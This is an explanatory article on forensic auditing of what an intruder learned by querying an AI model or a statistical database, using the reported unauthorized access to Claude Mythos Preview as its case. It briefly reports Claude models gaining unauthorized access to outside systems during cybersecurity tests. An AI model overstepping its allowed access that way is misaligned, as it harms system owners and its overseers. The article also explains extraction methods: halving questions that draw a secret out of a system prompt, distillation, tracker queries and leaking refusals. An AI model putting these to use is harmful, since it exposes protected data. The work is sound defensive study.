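# Reconstructing What an Adversary Learned from Querying a Model

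## What a defender needs to know after a model has been queried without permission

A person who gains unauthorized access to an AI model usually sends it questions and reads its answers, without taking any files. Afterwards, the organisation responsible for the model (the defender) must work out what the intruder learned. Its main evidence is a log of the questions and answers, if anyone kept one. Relevant research comes from fields that developed largely separately: the security of statistical databases, the mathematics of privacy, information theory, the study of copied models, and digital forensics. Most of it aims either to set an upper limit on what the intruder could have learned or to prove that the intruder learned a particular thing.

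### The Mythos Preview access of April 2026

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it declined to release generally because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a dozen launch partners (itself included) and around 40 other organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that, on the same day, a handful of people in a private online forum also gained access.

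The group that accessed Claude Mythos without authorization used the credentials of a forum member who works for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's conventions for the addresses of its other models, as described in The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), and from details that had leaked from Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup.

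The group then used the model regularly. Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, and two days later *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited it as saying that the group still had access, so the access lasted at least two weeks. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) is inconsistent about when it began, first placing it "just days after" release and later relaying the account that it began the same day. The same-day account is much better supported, but an investigator would want to confirm it because the start date determines which logs to pull.

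Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through one of its third-party vendor environments, and had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. These findings cover where the intruders went but not what they obtained. According to Hawley's *Anthropic's Most Dangerous AI Reportedly Accessed by Unauthorized Group Days After Launch*, the company had not confirmed whether it knew exactly how the group got in, whether it had cut off the access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive capabilities.

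Almost all public information about the content of the queries comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg. The source said the group was curious about new models and did not use Mythos for cybersecurity. It built simple websites, for example, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. SiliconANGLE, however, reported that the group avoided offensive tasks to evade detection. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models.

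The group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that it could query the model, but almost no evidence of what it had asked during the previous two weeks, since people choose what to put in a screenshot. Only a log could show that, and Anthropic may not have held the most complete one. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* reports that people familiar with the matter linked the activity to an external development platform rather than to Anthropic's production API (the interface through which customers' software reaches its models).

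### How a served model produces an answer

What a log can contain depends on how a language model gets from a question to an answer.

The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 or more. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, written $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. After "the meeting is on", the token "Monday" might get a probability of 0.3 and "Tuesday" 0.2. The serving software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a special end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

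Because the model samples its output, each logged answer is one of many it could have given. A defender who has kept the queries but lost the answers cannot reliably recover them by running the queries again, since the new answers may differ from those the intruder saw. Some services also return token probabilities, or only the highest few, with the text. These give an intruder much more information per query than the text alone, and a log that stores only the text will not show whether the intruder received them.

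The sequence that the model starts from is its *context*. It includes the user's message, or *prompt*, and earlier turns of the conversation. The operator normally adds a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions that the user does not see. Many services also use *retrieval*, in which software searches a store of documents, such as a company's contracts, before the model runs and copies passages that look relevant into the context. The intruder does not see the system prompt or the retrieved passages directly, but every token of the answer can depend on them. A log that records only prompts and answers therefore omits the most exposed material, and the defender may not be able to tell from it whether the intruder could have learned the contents of a given contract.

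### Four things an intruder may learn

"Disclosure" covers several quite different losses, and a method that measures one of them may be useless for another.

An intruder may learn *training data*. Suppose a developer trained a model on a collection of emails. The intruder types the first line of somebody's email signature, and the model completes it with that person's real phone number. The number came from the model's parameters, not from a document in the context. The developer has no index of what the parameters contain, so it is hard to list in advance what could leak this way.

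*Material in the context* is easier to trace. Suppose a bank's assistant retrieves a loan file, an intruder asks for a summary, and the summary includes the applicant's income. If the bank recorded which files the assistant retrieved, it has a complete list of the files that exchange could have exposed.

A third possible loss is the model itself, meaning its parameters or its capabilities. With enough well-chosen queries, an intruder may be able to calculate some of the parameters. The intruder can also collect answers in bulk and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges. The loss comes from the quantity of answers, none of which needs to contain anything confidential, so someone who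 reads the log one exchange at a time could miss it completely.

Finally, the adversary may have learned *dangerous know-how that the model can supply*. Hawley gives examples from Anthropic's testing of Mythos Preview. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In another test, it started from the catalogue number of a known vulnerability and produced a working exploit that gives full control of a machine, in under a day and for less than $2,000. Such an exploit may not have existed anywhere before the model wrote it. In that case the defender has no protected original to compare the log against, so someone with the right expertise has to read the answers and judge what they would enable. The people at risk are also different, since they are whoever runs the flawed software.

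A single incident can cause some of these losses and not others. If the Mythos group really only built websites, it gained no exploits, but it would still have collected samples of an unreleased model's output and perhaps learned something about any instructions the vendor had placed in the context.

### Transcripts and bounds

The *transcript* is the full ordered record of what an intruder sent to the system and what it returned, including refusals. The order matters because people build later questions on earlier answers. Refusals matter because they can reveal information. If an assistant discusses nine names on a list but declines to discuss the tenth, the intruder learns which name is sensitive. A real log often differs from the transcript. It may lack the context or the refusals, or it may mix the intruder's queries with other people's. The Mythos group used a contractor's valid credentials,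 so an investigator would probably have had to separate its queries from the contractor's legitimate ones before working out what they disclosed.

A defender can try to derive two kinds of limit from a transcript. A *lower bound on disclosure* is what the intruder demonstrably received or could have derived with a known method. An *upper bound on disclosure* is a limit that the intruder's gain cannot exceed, given stated assumptions. Defenders want the upper bound, but they tend to report that they found no evidence of disclosure, which is not an upper bound.

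An office assistant's system prompt might contain a six-digit door code and an instruction never to reveal it. An intruder asks whether the number formed by the first three digits is above 499, and the model truthfully replies "no". The intruder then asks whether it is above 249, and keeps halving the range. Ten questions are enough, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases and there are only 1,000 three-digit combinations. Ten more questions identify the last three digits. If the defender then searches the log for the code, the search will find nothing, because the model never wrote the code out. A report of "no evidence of disclosure" would accurately describe that search, even though the intruder now has the code.

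The search produced a lower bound of zero, which is compatible with any amount of disclosure. A better analysis of the same log would have allowed for the halving method and returned a lower bound of the entire code.

Counting the possible answers can give an upper bound on what the intruder learned. Suppose the log stops after ten yes-or-no answers. Those answers can come out in at most 1,024 different ways, so any strategy for choosing the questions can lead to at most 1,024 different final guesses. If the company picked the code at random from a million possibilities, the intruder's chance of naming it is at most 1,024 in 1,000,000, or about 0.1%. This limit holds only if the log is complete and the answers carried nothing beyond "yes" or "no". Real answers run to hundreds of words, so counting the possible answers then gives a far weaker limit.

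It also needs an assumption about *prior knowledge*, meaning what the intruder knew before the first query. If the first three digits are the branch number and the intruder used to work there, ten questions about the last three digits reveal the whole code, and the 0.1% figure is wrong by a factor of nearly a thousand. The log would be the same if a stranger had asked those ten questions.

*Collusion*, in which several accounts pool their answers, causes similar trouble because each account's log understates what was learned. If one account asks about the first three digits of a six-digit code and another about the last three, either log alone leaves a thousand codes possible, while the two together leave one. By Anthropic's count, the exchanges in the distillation case ran through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so an estimate that treated each account as a separate intruder would have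 been nearly meaningless.

Even a careful investigator searching its own logs can miss incidents, so finding no evidence of more does not put an upper bound on what happened. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, or records of the models' runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search had missed a set of transcripts it should have included, and that scanning them revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious.

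That investigation concerned a model's conduct, but the same reasoning applies to what an intruder gained. The first scan could rule out further incidents only in the transcripts it covered, and only to the extent that its search method would have caught them. The second result is much stronger because its coverage was much wider, though it still depends on whether the first pass recognised the right signs. Anthropic's April statement that it had no evidence of wider access to Mythos Preview would need the same details before anyone could treat it as a limit on how far access had spread: which logs the company searched, what it searched for, and how likely the search was to find it.

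### The statistical database

Computer scientists first posed the question precisely in the 1970s and 1980s for *statistical databases*, which answer aggregate queries (sums, counts, maxima) while keeping individual records secret. Census offices and hospitals want such databases because researchers need the totals but not the individual records.

An adversary can combine totals to learn a person's salary even when no single total reveals it. Suppose a payroll database reports that the twelve people in a department earn a combined 612,000, and later reports that the eleven other than its head earn a combined 530,000. Subtracting the second total from the first shows that the head earns 82,000. The database is now *compromised*, meaning that the answers given so far determine, or nearly determine, a protected value.

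This setting is in many ways easier to analyse than a conversation with a language model, where most questions are much less clear-cut. The defender can list the secrets beforehand, and each query has an exact mathematical meaning, so there is a definite answer to whether a set of replies reveals a salary, though computing it sometimes takes impractically long. The door code is similarly easy to analyse, because it is a single known secret and every reply about it is plainly true or false.

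Researchers classify auditing by when the check takes place. *Online auditing* means deciding whether to answer each query as it arrives, so that no compromise occurs. *Offline auditing* means determining from a finished log of queries and answers whether a compromise has occurred. A defender who learns of an intrusion two weeks after it began is doing offline auditing.

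## Checking a finished query log

Offline auditing needs an exact definition of compromise, and Dobkin, Jones and Lipton supplied one in *Secure Databases* (1979). The answers to a set of queries compromise a person's value if that value is the same in every database that would have given those answers. If the value differs between two of those databases, an intruder who saw only the answers cannot tell which value is right.

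This definition covers every way the intruder could combine the answers, including ones nobody has thought of yet. So when the assumptions hold, a clean result gives an upper bound that searching the log for the door code could not: the intruder cannot have deduced any protected value exactly.

### Sums of unrestricted numbers

Suppose a payroll database holds three salaries, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, in thousands, and the log contains three totals:

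$$x_1+x_2=110,\qquad x_2+x_3=130,\qquad x_1+x_3=120.$$

Although no query covers only one person, adding the first and third totals and subtracting the second gives $2x_1=100$, so $x_1=50$. The other two salaries are then 60 and 70.

To do this for any log of sums, write each query as a row with a 1 for every person it covers and a 0 for everyone else:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

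Adding, subtracting and scaling the answers corresponds to doing the same to the rows. The *row space* is the set of all rows that these operations can produce. The log determines person $i$'s salary exactly when the row space contains the *unit vector* $e_i$, which has a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Here, half of (row 1 − row 2 + row 3) is $(1,0,0)$, so the log determines $x_1$.

If the unit vector $e_i$ is in the row space, the log determines person $i$'s salary. The converse also holds, so a clean result can be trusted. If $e_i$ is not in the row space, some vector $z$ has $Az=0$ and $z_i\neq 0$. Adding any nonzero multiple of $z$ to the true salaries changes person $i$'s salary and leaves every logged answer the same. With only the first two totals in the log, $z=(1,-1,1)$ works. Salaries of 50, 60 and 70 give the same two totals as 55, 55 and 75, so the log determines nobody's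 salary.

The test uses only the list of people each query covered, so a defender who kept the queries but lost the answers can still run it.

Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, turned the idea into a working procedure, later called Audit Expert. They designed it to refuse live queries that would expose someone, but an investigator can also run a finished log through it. Audit Expert keeps a simplified matrix in place of the full history. It subtracts multiples of the stored rows from each new query. If nothing remains, the query added no information. Otherwise the remainder becomes a new stored row, and the procedure uses it to simplify the others. A row with a single nonzero entry means the logged queries have exposed that person.

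A database of $L$ people can yield at most $L$ independent rows, so storage stays bounded however long the log grows. In their 1989 survey, *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, Adam and Wortmann wrote that the method takes at most on the order of $L^2$ steps per query and concluded that it suited small databases. That conclusion is now dated, since 1,000 employees and 10,000 queries require around ten billion simple steps, a modest job for a laptop. An offline auditor can also use a faster variant from the original paper, which checks a whole set of queries together.

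Checking takes even less work if every query covers a continuous range, such as all employees with five to ten years of service. Adam and Wortmann report that it then takes on the order of $L$ steps per query, as long as the log has fewer than $L$ queries. Ranges are easier because each query links just two running totals. If the employees are listed in order of service and $P_j$ is the combined salary of the first $j$, the sum from person $i$ to person $j$ is $P_j-P_{i-1}$. Person $i$'s salary can be worked out from the log once a chain of these links joins $P_{i-1}$ to $P_i$.

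### When the values can only be 0 or 1

The row-space argument requires being able to shift the true values by any multiple of $z$, which real data often don't allow. Suppose $x_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ has a certain disease and 0 if not, and the database reports three cases among three named patients. Then $x_1+x_2+x_3=3$, so all three have the disease. The test doesn't detect this, because the matrix has the single row $(1,1,1)$ and its row space contains no unit vector. The test fails in the same way if a team's bonuses can't be negative and add up to zero, which means everyone's bonus is zero.

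Other cases are harder to spot. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives this log:

$$x+y+w=1,\qquad y+z=1,\qquad x+z=1.$$

If the values can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many solutions and none of the four values is fixed. The last two equations force $x=y$, so $2x+w=1$. If the values can only be 0 or 1, however, $w$ must be odd, so $w=1$. Then $x$ and $y$ are 0 and $z$ is 1, so the log determines all four values.

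If the row-space test finds a unit vector, the adversary can determine an individual value exactly, whatever values the data can take. But when the data is yes-or-no, the adversary could have determined individual values even if the test finds no unit vector.

There is probably no fast replacement that works for every log. *Auditing Boolean attributes* (Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan, 2003) proved that the problem is coNP-complete for sums of 0/1 values. If a patient's value is still secret, there is always a short proof, which consists of two databases that both fit the log but disagree about that patient. However, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case to find such a pair or show that none exists.

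*Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose every query in a log covers three patients and every answer is 1, so exactly one patient in each trio has the disease. Deciding whether any assignment of 0s and 1s fits a large set of such trios is a well-known hard problem. Suppose there is also one patient whom no query covers. The log determines that patient's value only if no assignment fits the trios, and then only vacuously, so a fast audit would also solve the hard problem.

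A truthful log always fits at least one assignment, the real one, so strictly speaking this argument does not cover it. But even if the auditor knows the real data, it can be just as hard to decide whether the log also fits an assignment in which the patient's value differs.

This is a worst-case result, and a defender with a few hundred queries and a week to spare may well get an answer from general-purpose constraint-solving software. Some logs are also provably easy to check. Kleinberg and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for 0/1 values when every query covers a range along one ordered attribute, such as age. The running totals are useful again here, because each total exceeds the one before it by 0 or 1, and each answer fixes the difference between two of them. Constraints that only limit differences can be solved by finding shortest paths through a network, which computers do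 quickly.

They also gave a quick way to prove that a log is safe, which Shmatikov describes. For each patient, the auditor looks for another with the opposite value who appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping the two patients' values would leave every answer unchanged, so the log cannot reveal either value. If every patient has such a partner, the log has exposed nobody. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, and the auditor needs a slower method.

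### Maxima, and maxima mixed with sums

A log of maxima needs a different test. Suppose the highest salary among persons 1 and 2 is 90, and the highest among persons 1 and 3 is 40. Person 1 earns at most 40, so person 2 must earn 90. The log doesn't reveal the exact salary of person 1 or person 3, since either could be the one earning 40.

The general test by Kleinberg and colleagues works the same way. It assigns each person a ceiling, equal to the smallest answer to any query that covers them. For each query, it then counts the people covered whose ceiling equals the answer. If there is only one, that person's value must be the answer. If no query singles anyone out, the log determines nobody's value. The test takes two passes through the log and, unlike the test for sums, requires the answers.

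When the numbers are unrestricted, auditing sums alone is easy, and so is auditing maxima alone. But Chin (1986) proved in *Security problems on inference control for SUM, MAX, and MIN queries* that auditing a mixture of the two is NP-hard, which again rules out a fast general method unless many other hard problems turn out to be easy. Mixed queries can make ordinary numbers behave like yes-or-no values, so the difficulty of the 0/1 case applies here too. For example, if $x+y=1$ and $\max(x,y)=1$, then one of the two is 1 and the other is 0.

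Jonsson and Krokhin worked out which types of query are easy to audit when values come from a finite list. Auditing only maxima or only minima is easy, but auditing both together is coNP-complete even for 0/1 data, as is auditing medians. The difficulty also depends on the possible values, since auditing geometric means is easy if each value is 0 or 1 but coNP-complete if each is 1 or 2. Adding a "highest salary" query to a system that reported only totals may therefore make every later audit much harder.

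### Trackers and overlapping queries

Searching the log only for queries about very small groups takes less time than doing the algebra, but it is a poor substitute. Early database designers used a similar test to protect privacy, refusing any query that matched too few people or nearly everyone. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that this rule gave little protection.

Their example is a college with twelve staff, whose database refuses queries that match fewer than two people or more than ten. An intruder knows that Dodd is the only female computer science professor and wants her salary. The intruder asks for the total salary of all the women, which is \$90,000, and then of the women who are *not* computer science professors, which is \$75,000. The database answers both queries because they match five and four people, and the difference of \$15,000 is Dodd's salary.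 The second query is a *tracker*, a permitted query that allows someone to calculate the answer to a forbidden one.

A tracker of this sort works for one target. A *general tracker* works for anyone in the database. If the system refuses groups smaller than $k$ or larger than $n-k$, where $n$ is the number of records, then any group $T$ with between $2k$ and $n-2k$ members will do. For a forbidden group $C$ that is too small, the intruder calculates

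$$q(C)=q(C\text{ or }T)+q(C\text{ or not }T)-q(\text{everyone}).$$

The first two terms together count the members of $C$ twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total leaves $C$. In the college, the seven men can serve as $T$. The men plus Dodd earn \$119,000, the women, including Dodd, earn \$90,000, and the whole staff earns \$194,000, so Dodd's salary again comes out as \$15,000. If the database refuses to total everyone at once, the intruder can add the men's total to the women's.

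Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite a result by Jan Schlörer that, if all the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups work as trackers, so an intruder could find one by guessing.

The row-space test still detects this attack without a list of known attacks, because the row for the women minus the row for the women who are not computer science professors is Dodd's unit vector. But the investigator needs to know who belonged to each group when the query ran.

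Trackers work because their queries overlap so heavily, which suggests limiting the overlap. Dobkin and colleagues calculated how much protection that gives. Suppose every query sums exactly $k$ values, no two queries share more than $r$ of them, and the intruder knows $l$ values in advance. Finding one more value then takes at least

$$1+\frac{k-(l+1)}{r}$$

queries. To isolate the target, the intruder has to cancel every other unknown value, and a value can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. The first query brings in at least $k-(l+1)$ values that need cancelling, and each later query can cover at most $r$ of them.

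If each query covers 20 people, any two queries share at most one person, and the intruder has no prior knowledge, exact compromise takes at least 20 queries. The same paper gives an attack that needs 39, provided the database has at least 381 records. With fewer than 210 records, no number of such queries is enough. A log with only 15 queries of this form is below the 20-query minimum, so an investigator can rule out exact compromise of unrestricted values without further calculation. But if the intruder already knew ten of the salaries, the minimum falls to ten queries, and the investigator can no longer rule out compromise this way.

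Real logs seldom look like this, because people ask about all patients and then about those on a certain treatment, and such groups overlap almost completely. If two groups of 20 can share 19 people, the minimum is two queries. Adam and Wortmann concluded that in typical settings the minimum was no practical obstacle to an intruder.

### Narrowing a value without fixing it

Everything so far concerns *full compromise*, where the answers determine a value exactly. An intruder may be satisfied with *partial compromise*, where the answers only narrow a value down or rule something out. Adam and Wortmann count it as a partial compromise if a user learns that a patient does *not* have a disease, or can estimate a number with a variance below a threshold that the administrator sets. Some threshold is necessary because almost any true statistic improves somebody's guess. For example, knowing a department's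 average salary makes it slightly easier to estimate the salary of anyone in it.

For amounts with known limits, the auditor can calculate the range of values consistent with the log. Suppose all salaries lie between 40 and 90 and the log contains only $x_1+x_2=110$. Person 2 earns at least 40, so person 1 earns at most 70, which narrows person 1's range from 40–90 to 40–70. For a longer log, the auditor finds the smallest and largest values of $x_1$ that satisfy every equation and every limit. Finding each one is a *linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem that software solves quickly, and the auditor needs two for every protected value. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* also treats the problem as a linear program, to make this check fast enough for live use.

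Linear programs also catch some compromises that the row-space test misses. With limits of 0 and 1, three values that sum to 3 must all be 1, and a linear program finds this. In Shmatikov's example, it finds that $x$ lies between 0 and 0.5, and the only whole number in that range is 0. Because of the hardness result, no fast method of this sort can be expected to catch every compromise, but any compromise it does catch is real.

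A range shows which values remain possible, but not which are likely. If nearly everyone in the company earns about 55, an intruder left with the range 40–70 can still make a very good guess. Turning the range into a probability requires an assumption about what the intruder believed beforehand.

When the secret comes from a finite list, the auditor can count the possibilities that remain. Jonsson and Krokhin study whether the log narrows a value to at most $K$ options, where $K=1$ is full compromise. For some types of query, this check is easy for one value of $K$ and coNP-complete for the next.

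### What carries over to free text

These methods assume that the answers are exact, that each query has a formal meaning, that the auditor knows what the intruder already knew, and that no unseen accomplice has other answers. All four assumptions are harder to justify for conversations with a language model, some more than others.

A database that returns 110 for a total supplies an equation. A model that samples its answer may write 110 once and 101 the next time. If the log contains even one false figure, there may be no database that fits all of it, and the formal definition then breaks down: with no databases left to disagree, Jonsson and Krokhin have to count every value as compromised. An auditor can allow for rounding by replacing each equation with a range. That works because rounding errors have a known maximum size, which a figure the model has made up does not. (Noise that a system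 adds on purpose, with a known distribution, calls for probabilities instead of equations.)

The lack of a formal query language is a more serious problem. Suppose an intruder asks how pay in the northern team compares with the rest, and the model replies that it is slightly better, mostly because of two senior people. The auditor has to decide which records the reply covers and how it constrains them, and two careful auditors could easily disagree. The reply also mentions senior staff, although the question did not. For memorised training data or dangerous know-how, the auditor cannot begin, because there is no list of protected values to put in the columns of the matrix.

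Prior knowledge was already a problem for databases. Dobkin and colleagues describe nine political donors whose database gives totals by industry and by region. The sugar donors gave \$120,000 in total and the north-eastern donors \$90,000. Each group has three members, and two donors belong to both. The north-eastern donor outside the sugar group gave \$60,000, and can therefore work out that the sugar donor outside the north-east gave \$90,000. In the row-space test, a known value adds one row containing a single 1. An investigator can rerun the test under several guesses about what the intruder knew, with very little extra computation, and report which guesses change the result.

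An investigator can also overestimate what the attacker learned. Adam and Wortmann point out that this algebra is useful only to an attacker who knows exactly who is in each group, and that in practice few people do. A unit vector in the row space shows that someone with that knowledge could have worked out one person's value from the answers, so the investigator should check whether the attacker could have known who was in each group.

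The auditor can easily handle collusion between accounts the defender knows about by putting all their queries into one matrix. A clean result can still be wrong if the defender has missed an account, which is partly why Adam and Wortmann doubted that auditing was usable in practice. Merging every account in the system would not solve this, because a few hundred legitimate analysts will probably have asked enough between them to determine almost every salary, even without an intruder.

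The method works for some language model services. The simplest case is a single secret with a known list of possible values, like the door code, because questions about its digits are easy to translate into constraints.

A more useful case is an assistant that turns questions into database queries. An employee asks about pay in plain English, the model writes a query, the database calculates a total, and the model puts the total into a sentence. The investigator should audit the database queries before the conversation. If all the assistant's information about salaries came from those totals, its replies cannot have disclosed more about salaries than the totals contain. This holds however the intruder phrased the questions or the model worded its replies.

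For this to be an upper bound, the database must have returned only aggregates, and the assistant must have had no other source of salary data, such as a retrieved document or its own training. The log must include every query the model ran, even if the result never appeared in a reply. It must also show who was on the payroll at the time of each query. If someone asks for the total payroll on Monday and again on Wednesday, and one person joined on Tuesday, the difference is the new employee's salary. An auditor who used Wednesday's staff list for both queries would record two identical rows and miss this disclosure.

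The conversation becomes useful again for the lower bound, because the assistant may have left out or garbled some of the totals. Suppose the assistant ran the three payroll queries from the start of this section and told the intruder the first two totals, 110 and 130, but described the third only as "more than 110". The database log determines all three salaries, so in the worst case the intruder could have learned that $x_1$ is 50. The replies alone imply that $x_3$ is 20 more than $x_1$ and that the two together exceed 110, so the intruder demonstrably received enough to conclude that $x_1$ is above 45.

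## Refusing queries as they arrive

The obvious way to prevent a compromise, rather than find it in the log later, is to run the offline test before every reply. The system computes the true answer to the new query, adds it to the log, and checks whether the log would now determine anyone's value. If so, it refuses to answer.

This design leaks information. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim first described the problem in a 2005 conference paper and analyse it in *Denials leak information* (2013). Suppose a user asks for the highest of five values and the system replies that $\max(x_1,\dots,x_5)=10$. The user then asks for $\max(x_1,\dots,x_4)$. The true answer is 8, which would show that $x_5=10$, so the system refuses. An answer of 10 would have exposed nobody, so the system would have given it. A user who knows how the system works can therefore infer from the refusal that the true answer is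 below 10, and so that $x_5=10$, which is the value the system was trying to protect.

An investigator who later tests only the answered queries will miss this, because the only answer in the log, 10, covers five people without singling out any of them.

Kenthapadi writes in *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* that an attacker could use some of the earlier auditing methods to compromise a large fraction of the people in a database. For example, suppose no two salaries are equal, and the attacker divides the staff into groups of four. In each group, the attacker asks for the highest salary among all four people, then among the first three, then among the first two. If the fourth person earns the most, the system refuses the second query, which exposes that person's salary. If the third person earns the most, the system refuses the third query, which exposes the third person's salary.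 Otherwise the attacker learns only that one of the first two earns the most. The attacker therefore learns one salary in half of the groups, or an eighth of all salaries.

Yes-or-no data can be much more exposed. Suppose the attacker lists 100 patients and asks, for each neighbouring pair, how many of the two have a certain disease. The system refuses when the total is 0 or 2, because the answer would expose both patients, and answers when the total is 1. A refusal therefore means that the two patients have the same status, and an answer means that they differ. After 99 queries the attacker has sorted all the patients into two groups, one with the disease and one without. If the disease is rare, the smaller group has it. Yet an offline test of the answered queries shows that no patient's status is determined, because every logged total is 1 and would still be 1 if every patient's status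 were reversed.

### Refusals the asker could have predicted

Kenthapadi and colleagues' solution is to have the system decide whether to refuse without using the true answer to the new query. A *simulatable* auditor bases that decision only on what the asker already knows: the queries so far, including the new one, and the answers already given. It is called simulatable because the asker could run a copy of the auditor and get the same decision.

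The proof that such refusals reveal nothing is short. Let $D$ be any database that fits the log so far. The auditor never consults the real data, so the probability of a refusal is the same whichever $D$ is the real one. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(D\mid \text{log, refusal})=\frac{P(\text{refusal}\mid D,\text{log})\,P(D\mid\text{log})}{P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{log})}=P(D\mid\text{log}).$$

The refusal does not change the asker's beliefs about the data. This holds for any prior knowledge, since the proof makes no assumption about $P(D\mid\text{log})$. The same argument applies to each refusal in the transcript. An investigator can therefore safely leave the refusals out of the calculation, but only if they can confirm that the system used a simulatable rule.

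The row-space test for sums of unrestricted numbers is already simulatable because it doesn't use the answers. For maxima, the auditor instead considers every answer to the new query that is consistent with the log, and refuses the query if any of those answers would expose someone.

There are infinitely many possible answers, but only their order relative to the earlier ones matters. The auditor therefore only needs to try each earlier answer, one number between each neighbouring pair, one number below them all and one above. If the log contains $t$ different answers, that makes $2t+1$ candidates, and the auditor can check each one with the ceiling test from the previous section.

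Suppose again that $\max(x_1,\dots,x_5)=10$ is the only logged answer. The auditor refuses $\max(x_1,\dots,x_4)$ because an answer below 10 would reveal that $x_5=10$. It also refuses $\max(x_5,x_6)$ because an answer above 10 would reveal $x_6$. It allows $\max(x_4,x_5,x_6,x_7)$. If the answer were below 10, any of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ could be 10. If it were above 10, either $x_6$ or $x_7$ could be the new maximum. An answer of exactly 10 would not single anyone out either.

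The price is that the auditor also refuses harmless queries. It would refuse $\max(x_1,\dots,x_4)$ even if the true answer were 10.

### Accepting a small risk of compromise

An auditor that refuses whenever some possible answer would expose someone must refuse every sum over yes-or-no data, which makes the database useless. Shmatikov points out that any sum of 0/1 values might equal the number of people covered, which would reveal that all of them have the value 1. The auditor could avoid refusing everything by consulting the actual values again, but that brings back the leak.

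A better approach is to accept a small probability of compromise. Suppose each of 100 patients independently has an even chance of having a disease. The total number of cases would reveal every patient's status if all of them had it, but the chance of that is far too small to justify refusing the query.

Kenthapadi and colleagues also replaced the all-or-nothing definition of compromise with a probabilistic one. It divides the range of possible values into bands and compares the probability that a person's value lies in each band before and after the answers. The answers are acceptable if, for every person $i$ and every band $I$,

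$$1-\lambda\;\le\;\frac{P(x_i\in I\mid\text{answers})}{P(x_i\in I)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, for example, no probability may fall below half its original value or rise above double. The auditor must keep probabilities within these limits over a set number of queries, and the operator sets the maximum chance of failure.

Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the bands are tenths. If two people's values add up to 1.9, both must be at least 0.9, so the probability that each value lies in the top band rises from 10% to 100%, well beyond the limit. A total over 1,000 people allows much weaker inferences about any one of them. Even if the total is two standard deviations above its expected value, the probability that one person's value lies in the top band rises only from 10% to about 11%, and the other bands change by less.

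For sums, the auditor draws many random databases that fit the answers already given and computes what each would return for the new query. It then checks whether each of those answers would push any probability outside the limits. If this happens for more than a small fraction of the samples, the auditor refuses the query. It doesn't use the real data to decide, so a refusal reveals nothing new about that data.

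The method assumes a particular distribution of values. If the auditor treats salaries as evenly spread when most are close to 55,000, it will miscalculate how much an answer reveals. The same happens if the attacker already knows some of the salaries. The refusals still reveal nothing, because the proof above holds for any prior knowledge, but some answers may reveal more than the auditor allowed for. *A Bayesian approach for on-line max and min auditing* (2008) partly addresses this with an auditor for maxima and minima that can account for a user's prior knowledge. It represents the relationships between values and answers as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, and does not need to assume that all the values differ. The operator still has to specify what the user knows, and usually has to guess when the user is an intruder.

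### How many useful answers remain

The extra refusals matter less if the database is large. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) studied how useful a database remains when an auditor protects its sums, and found that the auditor refused few queries when the database was large.

A database of $n$ unrestricted values can safely answer at most $n-1$ independent sum queries, because $n$ of them would determine every value. Ordinary users may never come near this limit in a database of 100,000 records, but they could reach it in an afternoon if the database covers a department of twelve. Overlapping queries can trigger refusals much sooner.

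A user can also exhaust the limit, deliberately or carelessly. Suppose a payroll lists three salaries, and one user asks for $x_1+x_2$ and then $x_2+x_3$. If the system answers both, it must from then on refuse to give any user the total payroll, $x_1+x_2+x_3$, which is the most useful figure in the database, because subtracting either earlier answer from the total would reveal one person's salary.

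To prevent this, the operator can enter the essential totals into the auditor's history before anyone uses the system. The auditor will then treat them as already answered and refuse any query whose answer would be unsafe combined with them. In the three-person payroll, this keeps the overall total available but rules out the total for any pair. The database can also safely answer more queries after somebody's salary changes, because the new figure is another unknown.

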